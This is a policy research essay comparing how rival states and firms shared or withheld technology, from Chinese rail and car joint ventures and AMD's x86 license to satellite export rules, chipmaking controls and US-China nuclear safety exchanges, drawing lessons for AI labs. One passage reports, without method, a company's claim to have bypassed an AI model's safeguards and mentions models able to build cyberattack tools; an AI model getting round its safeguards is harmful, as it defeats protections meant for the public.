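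The Defense Department still wanted better physical protection for the engine core and a payment of about $100 million, half of it before any sales. It would have preferred to refuse the license and press for an all-American engine. Flanigan answered that a new engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and that neither GE nor its main American competitor, Pratt & Whitney, seemed willing to pay for one alone. He conceded that the deal would strengthen Snecma in the long run. Shultz now supported the compromise. Nixon approved it in June 1973, on condition that France sign an agreement to protect the technology and not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

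The resulting engine, the CFM56, became the most successful line of commercial jet engines ever, according to the company that GE and Snecma set up to sell it. Snecma already built engines for French fighter jets, so it had the background to learn from GE. Ten years after the license, GE was still making the core. The safeguards probably contributed to that, but Snecma also had little reason to develop a competing core while it was earning money from every CFM56.

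### AMD's processors

AMD, an American chip designer, tried to license one generation of its technology while keeping the next. In 2016 it set up ventures with THATIC, a group of public and private Chinese investors that included the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* gives the price as $293 million plus royalties. In return, the ventures could develop processors from AMD's designs for x86, the instruction set that most personal computers and servers use. They sold the chips in China under the name Dhyana.

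The license covered AMD's first Zen design, which was about to become the basis of AMD's own main products. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in 2019 that the company was not licensing any further designs to the venture. AMD also said there were "significant protections" to stop anyone from reverse engineering the chips to develop later generations, but it didn't describe them in its statement.

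In June 2019 the US Commerce Department added the venture to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, and technology transfers stopped. By March of that year, AMD had already recorded $286 million in license revenue, almost the full price. Its partner could no longer expect further help.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that AMD had given China the "keys to the kingdom". According to the article, Pentagon officials wanted a national security review, but AMD refused, arguing that the review committee had no authority over joint ventures. AMD replied that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 onward and that no agency had objected. AMD said the Commerce Department had told it that the technology was unrestricted, and that faster processors were already on sale. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials can be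 uneasy about a deal without having the power to block it.

Hygon, the Chinese company that sells these chips, has continued to release x86 processors since the ban, so the license evidently left it with a design it could keep using and developing without AMD. It is unclear from outside how much of the later work is Hygon's own. China also had x86 technology from the Taiwanese designer VIA, which already had a venture in Shanghai, although VIA's chips were slower. AMD seems to have saved China several years on a design that was good but would soon be out of date.

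### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is the closest of these cases to AI safety work, though it had no Chinese co-owner. Microsoft gave young researchers frontier problems and experienced colleagues and let them publish, but it kept control of its own products. In VietNamNet's *Blocking research with China would hurt, Microsoft boss says*, the company's chief executive defends the work partly by citing the terms of use for its technology, which can restrict what customers do with software but can't control what former employees remember.

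MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) follows the Microsoft laboratory's best-known result, the 2015 paper on deep residual networks. The method made neural networks with many more layers possible, and the paper became the most cited in any academic field over the following years. Microsoft gained only a short head start, because the team published the method as soon as it won that year's main image-recognition contest.

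The paper's four authors had all left Microsoft by 2019. Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California. Two others went to Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company that the US government later put on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. The fourth helped found Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing. Wang (2016), in a Chinese magazine article, counted more than 500 former Microsoft staff at China's big technology companies, including Baidu's president.

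The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* argues that Microsoft's laboratory trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and strengthened China's military and surveillance state. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at MacroPolo, partly agrees. He thinks China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory. But closing it in 2012 might have sent its researchers to Baidu, which opened a deep learning institute in 2013, or to a Chinese military laboratory that published nothing. Sheehan also credits the laboratory with advances that helped the best American and European groups.

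Nobody has measured how much time the laboratory saved China, and we can't infer it from lists of famous former employees, because talented people tend to succeed wherever they train. The published method was not decisive, since every competitor received it on the same day. Experience of how a frontier research group works was much scarcer in China in the early 2000s, and it is the most likely candidate for decisive know-how in this case.

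### Five conditions for a decisive leak

| Case | What the foreign side shared | What it held back | The partner about ten years later | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains, from 2004 | Blueprints, manufacturing methods, training | Design principles and data | Built and exported its own 350 km/h trains | Three other suppliers for each one |
| Cars, mainly from 1984 | Existing models, production lines, training | Engine and transmission design | Assembled foreign models; few designs of its own | Many foreign makers |
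| CFM engine, from 1973 | Joint development of a whole engine | Access to the core | Shared a highly successful business; GE still made the core | Pratt & Whitney, or a European group |
| AMD, from 2016 | One generation of processor design | Later generations | Sold newer chips without AMD | VIA, with slower chips |
| Microsoft Research Asia, from 1998 | Research training and published methods | Control of products | Former staff led Chinese technology companies | Universities; later, Baidu |

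The rail contracts gave away decisive know-how, and the Microsoft laboratory probably did too. GE kept its core know-how, and the car makers kept most of what mattered. AMD falls in between. Five conditions help explain the differences, though each fits at least one case badly.

Know-how is more likely to leak if it is tacit and people work side by side, as they did at Microsoft's laboratory. But SAIC's staff worked with Volkswagen's for more than 20 years, and SAIC still had to buy a car design from Rover. The two staffs mostly shared a factory, so SAIC's learned to build a Volkswagen but not to develop one. The train suppliers, in contrast, taught a great deal in about three years, largely through documents and training courses. The kind of work people do together therefore seems to matter more than how long they do it. Engineers from two AI labs who ran safety tests together would learn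 a lot about testing, but would learn about training models only if the job required it.

The partner must also be able to absorb what it receives. After CNR Changchun imported Alstom's technology, its new wheels kept fracturing in service. Its engineers took the problem to Southwest Jiaotong University, where professors solved it by building a mathematical model of how wheel and rail interact. The ministry's research network included 25 universities and 51 laboratories and engineering centers, which could often explain the reasons behind a design when the foreign contracts had left them out. *International Joint Ventures and Internal versus External Technology Transfer*, a study of Chinese industry, also found that firms that did a lot of research gained most from the knowledge that ventures spread.

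Snecma had plenty of absorptive capacity, yet GE still made the engine core a decade later. Even an able partner learns little about something it can't examine and has no commercial reason to reproduce. BYD is the opposite exception because it started with almost no knowledge of cars, but it had made batteries for years, and that became the relevant expertise once cars were electric.

A company can sometimes keep the decisive part of a technology secret from its partner. GE could do this with its engine core because a finished engine reveals little about how to make one. An aviation analyst told FlightGlobal that nearly 100 airliners in China already carried the Leap, a newer GE and Snecma engine, and that local workshops would service many of them. But he thought the manufacturing methods behind the parts "cannot be reverse engineered".

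The train suppliers also held back what they thought was the decisive part, the principles of their designs, but this didn't protect them for long. They handed over blueprints, working trains and trained engineers, from which a capable partner could infer much of the rest. AMD held back its next generation. That keeps a company ahead only if it continues to improve quickly, and the partner keeps the older design for good. An AI lab that let a partner query a model on the lab's servers, without handing over the weights, would be closer to GE's arrangement.

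When a company has no local partner, its tacit knowledge leaves mainly through staff who move to other employers. Such moves explain most of what happened at Microsoft's laboratory and a good part of the spillover in cars, but much less of what happened with trains. The state-owned train manufacturers received the technology directly by contract and didn't need to hire anyone away from Kawasaki. If engineers had been changing jobs locally, patenting might have grown more near cities with train factories, but Lin and colleagues found no measurable difference. They found that patenting outside the train makers grew more in cities whose universities were strong in related fields, and they think planned cooperation with those universities carried the knowledge across the country. People can also move in the other direction, as Kaiming He did when he left Beijing for California.

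Finally, a refusal protects little if other suppliers would have sold the same thing. Kawasaki could have refused in 2004, but Siemens, Alstom and Bombardier were bidding for the same orders. Kawasaki's know-how was hardly decisive on its own, because China could have bought something similar from another supplier. A joint refusal would have withheld decisive know-how, but the four suppliers had no way to arrange one. Choi and Shin found a similar mismatch between a company's interests and those of its home country.

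The car industry is the difficult case for this condition, because many foreign makers wanted to enter China, yet competition between them did not force out their best technology. Chen and Tang attribute this to competition among the buyers. Between 1994 and 2014, China had roughly 120 car makers bidding against each other for foreign partners, while a single ministry did all the bargaining for trains. The number of willing suppliers matters less when the buyers are also competing.

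Governments can sometimes bargain on behalf of competing suppliers. Pratt & Whitney was also looking for a foreign partner in 1973, but any American company needed a license from Washington to export military technology. The Nixon administration could therefore insist on its conditions without worrying that Snecma would get the same core from another American firm. It still had to consider that if it refused, the Europeans might build an engine together without any American company.

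## When did refusing to share cost the refuser influence?

A government that refuses to share a technology can lose business to foreign suppliers, as the Nixon administration recognized in the case of GE's engine core. It can also lose contact with people whose work it wants to follow or influence. The United States has refused to share several technologies since the 1990s, and the results help show when refusal is worth those losses.

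### Satellites under weapons rules

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American satellite. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, describes how an insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would cover more Chinese launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee and invited engineers from Loral, which had built the satellite, and Hughes, which had been through a similar failure a year earlier. No American officials took part. Because the engineers' advice could also improve China's ballistic missiles, both companies later received heavy fines for allegedly helping China diagnose the failures.

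Congress responded in 1998 by putting commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) dates the change to March 15, 1999. Although the advice had concerned rockets, satellites and their parts now needed an arms export license, even for sale to an ally.

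American manufacturers then lost market share. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, showing that their share fell from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent afterward. France's Alcatel doubled its share from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory found a smaller drop, from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Companies in its survey blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

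In 2002 Alcatel began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts and so needed no American license. The Space Review, an online magazine, reported that Chinese operators had switched from satellites subject to American rules to European ones. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, complained in 2010 that this kind of marketing drew away customers and some of the best engineers.

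Hoffner thinks that critics of the rules exaggerated the effect of ITAR-free satellites. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession hit the American space industry just as the rules changed. The market-share figures also count a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, usually at least three years after it was ordered. The first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005, so such satellites explain very little of a decline measured up to that year. The most profitable "ITAR-free" model also turned out to contain American parts, which the parts' makers had exported without a license.

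The later figures fit the usual account even less well. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. Because of the delay between order and launch, manufacturers had won much of that business years earlier, under the same rules. The rules probably did lose them some sales, since foreign governments could set deadlines that no company waiting for an ITAR license could meet. But the rules can't have caused most of the decline if the industry recovered while they stayed the same.

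The stronger criticism is that the rules protected very little. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found "no noticeable benefit to national security" from weapons controls on commonly available satellites. Buyers could get equivalent satellites from other countries, and the United States then knew less about their plans. The departments still wanted some control, because even an ordinary satellite could give a less experienced country its first military communications. They proposed moving commonly available satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible export list and keeping military satellites, the best imaging satellites and help with foreign launches under the weapons rules.

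Congress allowed the move, which took effect in November 2014, but kept the ban on sales to China. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, notes in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026) that foreign companies still market products as ITAR-free to win business. In August 2026 the White House gave the departments 120 days to update their space export rules again.

### NASA and the Chinese space station

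In 2011, as NASA and its partners finished assembling the International Space Station, Congress restricted the agency's work with China. Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget, put the restriction into the agency's annual funding law. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from coordinating bilaterally with China's government or Chinese-owned companies, and from paying to host Chinese visitors (Aerospace Corporation, 2025). It allows some exceptions for activities that officials certify carry no risk of technology transfer.

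China built its own permanent space station, Tiangong, between 2021 and 2022. The American ban didn't cause the project, since the Chinese government had approved a plan leading to a space station in 1992 and launched a small test station within months of the amendment. An essay published by CSIS argues that the amendment gave China a reason to speed up its space program, which is possible. At most, the ban made the project more urgent and closed off any chance of joint work on the American-led station.

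The loss of contact is easier to see. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, then reversed the decision and called it a misunderstanding. In Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that the two countries could not even coordinate their space science. The CSIS essay also notes that NASA's work with Russia taught each side what the other's space agency could do and how it was organized. NASA has had far fewer chances to learn that about China.

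The amendment has probably discouraged more contact than it forbids. NASA arranged with its Chinese counterpart to observe the landing site of the Chang'e-4 moon probe, but Brian Weeden, a space policy analyst, told a panel covered by The Space Review that the amendment had worked as a prohibition in practice. The US Space Force, which the amendment doesn't cover, can warn China when an object may come close to its Tiangong space station.

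Dean Cheng, a specialist on China's space program, raised a good objection at a 2025 debate that The Space Review also covered when he asked what China wants from cooperation. If Chinese officials had little interest in working with NASA, the United States gave up less influence than critics suppose. Cheng thinks both American parties support the amendment. Nobody can say how much know-how it has kept from China, because the joint projects never happened.

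### Huawei and the standards meetings

Under American export rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign company can count as exporting it. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. This caused trouble in standards bodies, where companies agree on the technical rules that let phones and networks from different makers work together. An American engineer who presented a proposal to a meeting that included Huawei staff now risked breaking the law.

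The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) acknowledged that Huawei and its affiliates were still taking part in many important standards organizations. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had received requests to clarify what American companies could do in those organizations, and some companies had held back in the meantime. Restrictions meant to isolate Huawei had therefore partly kept its American competitors out of standards work.

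The Commerce Department took five years to undo this. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, describes most of the events.

| Date | What the Commerce Department allowed |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Some work with Huawei on 5G standards, under a temporary license |
| June 2020 | Release of certain low-level technology to Huawei in order to develop a standard |
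| September 2022 | Release of specified items to other listed organizations in standards work |
| July 2024 | Release of certain technology and software for standards work, outside the export rules altogether |

The bureau reasoned in 2020 that American companies had to be able to work in these standards bodies for their proposals to get full consideration. It is hard to tell whether their absence changed any standard. The government was able to let engineers resume discussing what a standard required without taking Huawei off the Entity List, so the restrictions on selling it chips continued.

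### Chipmaking equipment

The best argument for refusal comes from the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. These machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of those, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer detail.

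The United States has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and extended the restrictions to high-end DUV machines in October 2023, according to Asia Times (2026). China's chips have since stayed well behind the most advanced ones. The Kirin 9030 Pro, designed by Huawei and made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, was the country's most advanced chip when it came out in late 2025. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

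China could try to compensate by packing several less advanced chips together. Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines, told Kuo (2026), in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*, that such packaging improves performance but can't fully replace EUV. Zeiss earns money from EUV, so it isn't neutral. But the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China and isn't inclined to be optimistic about it, also concluded that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants.

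The lead could last a long time. ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) used ASML's history to estimate when China will produce lithography machines on a commercial scale. The starting estimate is the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reached a similar view, comparing China's progress to ASML's about 15 years before chipmakers were using its EUV machines in mass production.

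China may catch up in less time than ASML took to develop the technology, because its engineers know that the method works and have generous state support. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) covered a report in July 2026 that China had built its own DUV machines. This makes the early end of the forecast range more plausible, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because building a machine is much easier than producing it reliably in quantity.

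The controls have also had gaps. The pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026) points out in *Lithography War* that Chinese factories kept making advanced chips with the Western machines they could still buy. About 350 of these machines are in operation. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would ban sales of all immersion machines to China, and the Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing those already there. Chinese AI developers have also smuggled in American chips and rented computing power in Southeast Asia.

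Even so, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to a United Nations panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). American companies' enormous spending explains part of that gap, but the equipment controls have very likely helped preserve it, since China can't replace the missing chips with its own.

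### Chinese models in American companies

Scarce chips have not stopped Chinese models from spreading in the United States. In a joint investigation published on November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee found Chinese open-weight models in use at companies ranging from startups to the Fortune 500. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the committees consulted.

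Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified the model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer.

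The chairs compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which spread through the United States because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. DoorDash's evidence suggests that models are easier to replace. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops releasing new ones. Companies that need regular improvements face a greater risk of dependence, and the chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

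*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that American companies chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good enough. No government refusal pushed these companies away from American models, which were on sale to them throughout. But American developers kept their best weights closed for commercial reasons. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes that Meta, Google and Nvidia publish weights, but their models trail the Chinese open models on coding and other tests. As a result, a company that wants to modify a strong model and run it on its own servers often ends up with a Chinese one.

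Government policy may have contributed indirectly. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers had learned to use computing power efficiently largely because they had to. Models that need less computing power are cheaper to run, so the chip controls may have made Chinese models more attractive to customers. State subsidies also keep prices down, and the House chairs accuse Chinese developers of saving money by distilling American models. Nobody has separated these effects, and low prices would favor the Chinese models whatever the cause.

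### The June cutoff and the Shanghai agreement

The Trump administration tried an outright refusal on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those working in the United States, from using Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the day after the ban. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

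Allies had no warning of the ban. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which test models for dangers that affect Americans too. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the episode encouraged other countries to build AI that doesn't depend on American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technology, called it "another wake-up call". The refusal clearly caused some of that effect, but 46 countries were already funding about 135 national AI projects in 2026, too many to have started within three weeks.

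A month later, on July 16, China and its partners signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will promote cooperation and global rules for AI. It has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten of them are African. Asia Times counts 28 partners, presumably leaving out China.

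The American cutoff can't explain the organization's creation, because China's premier had proposed it a year earlier. The Jamestown Foundation says members benefit mainly from access to models, and it compares the project to the development bank that China set up in the 2010s. China was already giving its models away, and they had spread quickly in Africa and Latin America, so openness and price account for most of the appeal. American restrictions give China another argument, and PBS reported that President Xi Jinping used his speech in Shanghai to criticize American curbs on sharing technology.

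The cutoff also didn't stop governments from joining American projects. Ten new partners, including the EU and Germany, joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains, around its summit on June 25 and 26, while the restrictions were still in force. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and then signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. Many governments evidently want access to both countries' technology and will accept it from whichever country offers it.

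### When refusal protects a lead

The equipment controls worked because China couldn't buy an EUV machine from anyone else and couldn't soon build one. Weapons controls on ordinary communications satellites failed because buyers could get satellites elsewhere and could soon build their own. Whether there were other suppliers mattered in the joint ventures too, but a refusal also has to hold the other side back long enough to justify the lost sales and resentment it causes. A ten-year delay in chipmaking can justify a lot of both.

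Refusing to share an AI model may gain much less time. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. The partners had five months to fix flaws in their software, so the restriction may well have been worthwhile, but it did not secure a lasting advantage.

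In space and telecoms standards, the United States mainly withheld its own participation. China continued with its space station and Huawei kept attending standards meetings, so neither lost much from the Americans' absence. Staying away makes sense if taking part would reveal something decisive. Otherwise it is better to attend and limit what engineers may disclose, which is roughly the policy the Commerce Department eventually adopted for standards.

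AI labs now face the same choice about safety work. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organizations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for AI models. An American lab that declines keeps its unpublished testing methods private but has no say in which tests other countries adopt. It could instead take part and contribute only published tests, which would give it a chance to influence what those countries adopt without revealing its private methods.

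## What have rival states shared about the safety of other dangerous technologies?

Rival governments have sometimes tried to share ways of making nuclear technology safer. An unauthorized launch or a reactor accident in one country can kill people in others, so a government may want even its enemies to have good safeguards. It also has weapon designs that it would never willingly give them.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

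A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming system until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer can't set the weapon off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The order required extra money from Congress.

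The Kennedy administration hoped that the Soviet Union would fit similar locks. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American safeguards in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Soviet engineers could learn from such descriptions that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked.

Early permissive action links (PALs) relied on a simple idea, a switch that interrupts the arming circuit until it receives a code. An engineer who hears this can design a switch for a different weapon without learning how an American warhead produces its explosion. Sharing the idea also did little to weaken the American locks, because their security depended mainly on keeping the codes secret. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

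China asked for the same help in the early 1980s and didn't get it. It made the request through Harold Agnew, who had visited its nuclear test site as a private citizen. Agnew was a former director of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. Their reading was doubtful, because the treaty bans helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons but recognizes countries that tested one before 1967 as nuclear powers, and China had done so in 1964. Agnew called the refusal very shortsighted. By 1994 Siegfried Hecker, who then directed Los Alamos, and his colleagues thought China might have got help with PALs from Russia instead.

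The treaty was a more serious obstacle in the case of Pakistan, which first tested a weapon in 1998. According to RAND, American officials also worried that better locks would make Pakistan confident enough to keep its weapons closer to launch, which could have increased the overall danger. After September 11, 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not supply PALs. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected an American lock might contain a secret off switch.

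### Does complexity make safety harder to share?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that rivals who barely know each other can share simple safety technology, but that complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, so experts must work closely together to share it. This requires trust, because each side might reveal something sensitive while explaining how its equipment works.

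The Soviet case fits this argument well. Ding considers contact between American and Soviet weapons experts in the early 1960s weak, yet the idea of a coded lock still reached the Soviets. RAND instead credits a history of engagement between the two countries. Ding's reading seems to better explain how the Soviets learned of the idea, since anyone can learn from a public speech without knowing the speaker. Earlier contact may still have made Soviet officials more willing to believe what they heard.

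China's request is harder for Ding to explain. Chinese weapons scientists already had enough contact with Americans to show a former Los Alamos director around their test site, and they were asking for a technology the United States had publicly described two decades earlier. Washington refused on legal grounds before anyone had to work out how to explain the technology. American PALs had also become more complicated by then. Engineers had built the later ones deeper into the weapon to keep a thief from simply bypassing them, so a full explanation would have revealed more of the warhead's design.

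Some safety features are part of a warhead's design. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off its conventional explosive at any single point won't cause a significant nuclear explosion. Designers can also use insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that Chinese warheads apparently had neither feature and relied on careful handling. An American who explained how to add them would have been helping China redesign its warheads. Insensitive explosives also suit warheads on mobile missiles, which China was then developing. The United States therefore had good reason to treat these features differently from a lock, even though they would have made Chinese weapons safer.

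### Securing nuclear material, laboratory to laboratory

Nuclear material can be protected without anyone discussing how a warhead works. "Material protection, control and accounting" means guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, limiting who can reach them, and measuring them often enough to notice if some goes missing. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia had enormous quantities of this material and little money to guard it. The American weapons laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts, with support from a US program to secure former Soviet weapons.

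Ding's argument fits the Russian case well. The work was complex and depended on specialists who visited each other's sites and came to trust one another. The two sides also met as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither expected the other to gain much basic weapons knowledge from the contact. China, with about 45 tests, had far more to learn.

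American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in nuclear accounting in 1984. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories, and Hecker credits their group with laying the foundation of China's system for tracking nuclear material. On his first trip to China, in 1994, he found security at the country's main civilian nuclear institute lax or nonexistent. He saw it change dramatically over about 40 later visits.

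A formal program between the two countries' weapons laboratories followed. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how it differed from the Russian one: it had a much smaller budget, each side paid its own way, and officials from six American government bodies oversaw the work. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved.

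The program's main project was a joint demonstration at the civilian institute near Beijing in the summer of 1998. The Chinese side provided a vault containing real nuclear material and instruments that could measure it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied security sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from the two countries had worked out the specifications together beforehand. They had to discuss how to detect a theft, but they did not need to discuss the warheads that the material might end up in.

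Each side could also decline a project. The Americans proposed pooling records of ground tremors from mines, which would have helped both countries distinguish mining blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because the data might have let the Americans work out how powerful those tests had been. Measurements collected for a harmless purpose can reveal a secret, which is also a problem for methods of inspecting AI models without exposing how developers built them.

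The exchanges had begun to influence Chinese export policy. In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on controlling sales of nuclear technology, and 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. China's government issued new export rules that same week. The government must have drafted the rules earlier, so the workshop can't have caused them, but it showed the scientists how they could help enforce them. The American embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" to the military side of China's nuclear industry.

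### How the Cox report ended the exchanges

The congressional inquiry that stopped this work began with the satellite failures that had led to the heavy fines for Loral and Hughes. The committee, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, extended its investigation to the nuclear weapons laboratories in October 1998. *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (U.S. House Select Committee, 1999) concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and saved itself years of work. It listed China's sources as espionage, published research and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American laboratories.

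The committee objected that the exchanges' official meetings gave Chinese visitors a chance to meet American weapons scientists privately and identify possible informants. Cooperation can do this kind of harm even if everyone keeps to the agenda. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) replied that everyone involved had recognized this risk from the beginning and taken steps to manage it, and that the committee had ignored those steps. Di Capua worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which took part in the program, so he was defending his own institution's record.

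American intelligence agencies confirmed the espionage but were more cautious about its effects. The Congressional Research Service (2000) quotes their finding that stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons. A separate panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also warned against losing the benefits of scientific contact out of concern for secrecy.

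The exchange program probably wasn't the source of the most important leaks, because its joint projects didn't start until 1997. According to the Cox committee, the thefts began in the late 1970s, and a Chinese document containing details of the W-88, the most advanced American warhead, reached the CIA in 1995. China tested its new, smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996. However, Chinese scientists had been visiting the American laboratories since the 1970s, and nobody can rule out that some of those earlier contacts helped Chinese intelligence.

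The Americans also gained information. Agnew brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site for Los Alamos to analyze, and three of the five Americans who went there in 1990 worked in intelligence. A scientist who had twice visited China's weapons academy wrote for the Arms Control Association that the hosts were "if anything, more forthcoming" than Americans were with Chinese visitors. But during Hecker's week at the academy in October 1994, its staff carried out a nuclear test elsewhere in China, and nobody mentioned it to him.

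The committee recommended, among other things, that five agencies' inspectors general examine the risks of the exchanges, according to the Acronym Institute. Members of Congress and government agencies went much further and strongly discouraged the exchanges, and China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years. Newspapers reported that the FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

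When the Bush administration tried to restart the program in 2003, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. American officials were willing to say that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited both countries. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that the Cox report had hurt Chinese weapons scientists too, because the public, and even some of the scientists' relatives, now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

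Cooperation continued through China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 a jointly planned training center for nuclear security opened outside Beijing. This is the best evidence that rivals can share complex safety knowledge when they keep it separate from weapons work. Hecker believes that the civilian specialists passed much of this knowledge on to the weapons academy, but he no longer had the direct contact he needed to check. NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since stopped official joint work on nuclear security. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently at the training center in July 2026.

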